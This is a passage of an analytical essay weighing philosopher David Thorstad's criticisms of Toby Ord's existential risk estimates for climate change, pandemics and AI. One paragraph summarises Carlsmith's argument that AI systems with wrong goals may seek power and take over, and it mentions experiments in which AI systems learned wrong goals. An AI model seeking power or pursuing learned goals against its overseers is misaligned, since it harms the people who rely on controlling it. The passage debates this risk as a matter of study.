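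The gap between the two estimates widens when they cover the same period. Burning all the fossil fuels would take around 400 years, and Halstead thinks the chance of doing so within a century is plausibly at least ten times smaller. Even if we reject his emissions model and use only his upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of reaching 1,200 ppm by 2100, Ord's estimate would require permanent collapse to be virtually certain at that concentration. Ord doesn't believe that, because he expects a lot of habitable land to remain even in a far hotter world.

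The existential risk from moderate warming is harder to rule out. Halstead gives a 5% chance of 4°C of warming. At that probability, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would require 4°C to lead to permanent collapse 1 time in 50, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 would require 1 time in 5,000. His evidence on food and income makes 1 in 50 look much too high, but it can't show that the true rate is as low as 1 in 5,000.

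Halstead takes Ord's estimate to rest largely on the moist and runaway greenhouse effects, but Ord says it comes mainly from mechanisms nobody has identified. Halstead doesn't know how to put a limit on errors in the models. He suggests that these errors may largely cancel out, since emissions could also be protecting the world from an ice age that the models fail to predict. This is unconvincing over a century, because the IPCC is virtually certain that changes in Earth's orbit won't cause widespread glaciation in the next thousand years, and nobody has similar grounds for confidence that rapid warming won't happen.

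The report therefore supports reducing Ord's figure by a factor of ten, and quite possibly by much more, for the routes that scientists have identified at extreme temperatures. It doesn't justify applying Halstead's 1 in 100,000 to everything Ord meant to include. Thorstad's narrower claim that extinction is very unlikely even in the worst cases is better supported.

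## What the climate case says about how risk estimates are made

Thorstad began with a risk that is comparatively easy to check. If a widely cited estimate is far too high even there, estimates of risks that nobody can check as well may be worse. The following reconstruction of his argument combines points from his posts and interviews:

1. Climate change is one of the existential risks for which there is the most evidence.
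2. Ord's widely cited estimate of it has little support and is far too high.
3. Effective altruists' estimates for engineered pandemics and AI rest on the same kind of personal judgement, with less evidence to correct it.
4. Those estimates are therefore probably too high as well, unless someone can give strong separate evidence for them.

Thorstad put this more bluntly in a 2025 interview with the bioethics podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, comparing effective altruists to the boy who cried wolf and asking, "where were the wolves?" He said people had looked at asteroids, climate change and nuclear war and found each very unlikely to end humanity. By his account, effective altruists then said the danger lay in future biotechnology or AI, where there is much less evidence.

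### What makes a claim extraordinary

Thorstad often says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. When the podcast's hosts, Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert, asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he means that it is implausible. He finds that he and effective altruists usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence for the claims in dispute. They still disagree about priors, and he doesn't know how to resolve that disagreement.

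Thorstad has reasons for starting with a low probability of extinction. Many species last for millions of years, and humans are numerous, widely spread and able to make vaccines. He knows of only one mammal that a disease has wiped out, a species of rat on Christmas Island. These are good reasons to expect people to survive natural hazards, but they are weaker for dangers that no earlier species could create.

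Pierson objected that some extraordinary claims turn out to be true. In 1750, predictions of moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd, and nobody could have found much evidence for them. Thorstad replied that the difficulty is recognising the true claims among the false ones. He imagined a rich foundation in the 1930s that stopped feeding the hungry so that it could help future generations. He said it probably wouldn't have foreseen the Second World War and might well have funded eugenics.

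The hosts also pointed out that effective altruists had worried about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI before most people did. Thorstad answered that they had warned of pandemics and AI that would end humanity, which hasn't happened, and that some people in related circles had earlier given the same warning about nanotechnology. This record counts against anyone who confidently predicted imminent extinction, but hardly at all against Ord. A 1 in 30 risk over a century is about 1 in 600 over five years, so Ord would also have expected no such catastrophe yet.

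### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad uses "regression to the inscrutable" to describe how concern shifts towards the risks that are hardest to study. As researchers find less to fear from asteroids or climate change, effective altruists worry more about AI and engineered pathogens.

Pierson suggested that this might be reasonable, because if the risks we can check turn out to be small, most of the remaining risk must come from the ones we can't check. Thorstad agreed that any large remaining risk would come from those, but said this doesn't show that the remaining risk is large. He thinks that when the more plausible dangers turn out to be small, we should lower our estimates for the others too.

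Gibert compared this to an author who believes every sentence in a book but also expects the book to contain a mistake. If we know that one of the book's 50 sentences is false, finding that the first 49 are true shows that the last is false. Without that knowledge, finding 49 true sentences is no reason to distrust the last one. Thorstad thinks existential risk is like the second case, because nobody has independent evidence that something will end humanity this century.

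This shows that ruling out some risks shouldn't raise estimates of the others, but Thorstad needs a further argument to show that it should lower them. If the risks are unrelated, showing that an asteroid won't kill everyone doesn't change the risk from AI. The AI estimate should fall only if something connects the two estimates, such as a shared habit of seeing dangers that aren't there.

Even then, the fall may be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good method of spotting dangers is right 1 time in 10 and a bad one is right 1 time in 1,000. If we think Ord is equally likely to be using either, there is about a 5% chance that the next danger he names is real. After five false alarms, that chance falls only to about 3.8%, because even the good method is wrong 9 times in 10.

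Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for existential risk from climate change looks at least ten times too high for the dangers scientists have identified. This is better evidence against him than climate change failing to end civilisation would be, because it concerns how he chooses his numbers, and he never predicted that climate change would end civilisation. His estimate for AI is 1 in 10, a hundred times his climate estimate, so it can't consist of probability that he moved over from climate change.

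### The same test for pandemics and AI

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. Thorstad argues in a December 2023 post that Ord does not support either estimate.

Ord's evidence on natural pandemics is mostly reassuring. The great bubonic plagues killed between a quarter and half of the people in some regions, but civilisation there recovered. Ord thinks crowding and travel have since made humanity more vulnerable while medicine has made it less so, and he doesn't know which effect is larger. He doesn't show how he gets from this evidence to his estimate of 1 in 10,000, and he gives no calculation for his climate change estimate either.

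Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment to Thorstad's claim that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 wouldn't cause a single existential catastrophe. COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected, so Byrnes thinks we should instead imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics and ask how many would kill more than 50% or 90% of those infected, and what would happen next.

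Byrnes is right about the comparison. If there are about four pandemics in a century, Ord's figure means that roughly 1 in 40,000 pandemics would end in existential catastrophe, and such a pandemic would probably be nothing like COVID-19. But Byrnes says he doesn't know the answers to his own questions. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Thorstad's article on a forum, replied that Thorstad was complaining that Ord hadn't addressed those questions either.

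Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics depends on what people might do with biotechnology. He describes laboratory escapes, an experiment that made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, and a Soviet weapons programme that employed 9,000 scientists. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but doesn't think they support the estimate. A thousand-page report for the US government on the risks of experiments like the H5N1 one modelled at most 80 million deaths. According to one expert, the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

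Ord also cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out deadly nerve gas attacks, as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad disputes this and points out that even a group with that aim would need the means.

Byrnes objected that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, while the Soviet scientists used 1980s technology. Nobody can have direct evidence about what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. Grilo replied that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. The Soviet failure is therefore only modestly reassuring, but Ord still has to explain how future technology would make a catastrophe as likely as 1 in 30.

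Thorstad goes further and says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. One commenter pointed out that the earlier post he relies on cites only two papers, with seven authors between them, and a panel of four experts. Another commenter mentioned a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants estimated existential risk from biology. The experts raised their estimate from 0.7% to 1% during the tournament, while the superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, lowered theirs from 0.1% to 0.01%. Ord's figure is about three times the experts' final estimate and more than 300 times the superforecasters'. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so they may not represent their fields.

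Thorstad has shown that Ord's pandemic figures, like his climate figure, lack support. Showing that the pandemic figures are far too high is harder. For climate change, Halstead could compare the carbon people might burn with the amount needed for a runaway greenhouse, but nobody has a comparable limit on the pathogens someone could design in a laboratory.

Thorstad extends his doubts to AI by criticising a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that people may build powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, and that these systems would seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised this to over 10%. Thorstad put the chance at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that a system could find power useful without pursuing it by any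 means, just as Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank. He accepts that AI systems have learned wrong goals in experiments, such as collecting keys instead of opening chests, but finds no example close to the scale Carlsmith's argument needs. However, there is more evidence about AI than when Thorstad began his series, and he told the podcast *Into AI Safety* in 2025 that the data behind some arguments for AI risk had already been getting much better. As of late 2026, AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, so researchers can study their actions as well as their answers. Thorstad offers as reassurance that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, said it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but this is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act. There is still no direct evidence about systems that could overpower humanity, so AI risk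 remains much harder to assess than climate risk.

### Putting numbers on the unknown

Thorstad thinks a forecast reflects the truth, random error and the biases of the forecaster's community. If a question is hard enough, he argues, the error and bias outweigh the truth, and readers should almost completely ignore the number, though he worries that they won't. He also doubts that forecasters who do well on questions about the next year or two can predict what will happen to humanity over centuries.

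Averaging can inflate risk estimates further. If nine people put a risk at 1 in a million and one puts it at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, but the median is 1 in a million. Averages therefore need care, but this doesn't explain the pandemic results, because the tournament reported medians.

For very uncertain questions, Thorstad is more sympathetic to ranges of probabilities, or to the scenario planning that governments and oil companies use. Using ranges would weaken his claim about Ord, though. Someone might reasonably give a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 for unknown climate mechanisms. Ord's figure would then be at the top of the range, and the main complaint would be that he was too precise.

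Thorstad's *Bio(un)ethical* interviewers recalled him saying that, if he had to give a number, he would put total existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6. That is around 1 in 600, which is higher than Ord's estimate for climate change. It is also hard to reconcile with Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million for AI by 2070, since he thinks climate change, nuclear war and pandemics are also unlikely to end humanity.

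Thorstad's case for much smaller probabilities is clearest in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). People can make countless strong claims about the distant future, and most of them contradict one another. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 such claims can each have a 1% chance, and nearly all the others must be far less likely. As a joke example, he would give a probability below 10^−100 to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever.

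This works well for a detailed story like the carols, but less well for a broad outcome. Many different sequences of events could lead to extinction or permanent collapse, and someone can think each is very unlikely without thinking it very unlikely that at least one of them will happen.

Ord's argument about flawed analyses also applies to Thorstad's own figure for AI. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that Carlsmith's argument is sound, but accepts his original 5% risk if it is. Their estimate must then be at least 1 in 2,000, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's. To agree with Thorstad, they would have to be more than 99.999% sure that Carlsmith is wrong.

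The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has used similar reasoning to defend longtermism. He argues that even if we are 99% confident in a model on which little is at stake, a 1% chance of enormous stakes can decide what we should do. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that it gives a bold claim a sizeable probability without offering new evidence for it. It also can't be repeated indefinitely, since three independent claims with a 1% chance each have only a 1 in a million chance of all being true.

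Yetter-Chappell replied that he was explaining how to allow for uncertainty between models, not arguing for any particular probability. He also said that Thorstad can't treat his own priors as the default and ask everyone else to argue against them. This seems right, because a claim that a risk is below 1 in 5 million needs an argument just as much as a claim that it is 1 in 20. Thorstad can give a better argument for climate change than for AI, because the evidence about warming directly supports a low estimate.

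### How far the climate error carries over

A single bad estimate is a small sample, and Thorstad chose this one partly because it seemed much too high, so it can't show how common such errors are. But he later examined pandemics and AI separately, and his doubts about those risks depend mainly on what he found there.

Ord may also have made a kind of error that matters much less for his larger estimates. If he had allowed 1 in 1,000 too much for unknown mechanisms in every risk, correcting this would reduce his climate estimate to zero, but his estimate for engineered pandemics only from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 31.

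The lower climate figure came from Halstead, himself a longtermist, and Ord later accepted that some of the evidence had become more reassuring. This is some evidence that effective altruists correct their mistakes. But Halstead could draw on decades of climate science from outside the movement, and there is nothing comparable for engineered pandemics or hostile AI. Thorstad complains that people funded to study these risks often publish their arguments in trade books and forum posts. He wants them to use peer-reviewed journals, where experts would check the work first.

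Most effective altruists give climate change a low priority, so Ord's high estimate didn't favour the causes they prefer. That counts against the suspicion that they exaggerate only the risks they want to work on. But if Ord tends to round up when he is unsure, his other estimates could still be too high. Lowering the climate estimate was also convenient for anyone who would rather spend the money on AI risk, so it doesn't show that effective altruists would be as willing to lower their estimates of AI risk.

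Suppose Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are too high by the same factor as his climate estimate, which is ten to a hundred for the extreme routes that scientists have identified. Their combined risk estimate would fall from about 1 in 7.5 to between 1 in 75 and 1 in 750. Even 1 in 750 is higher than the 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change that Thorstad criticised.
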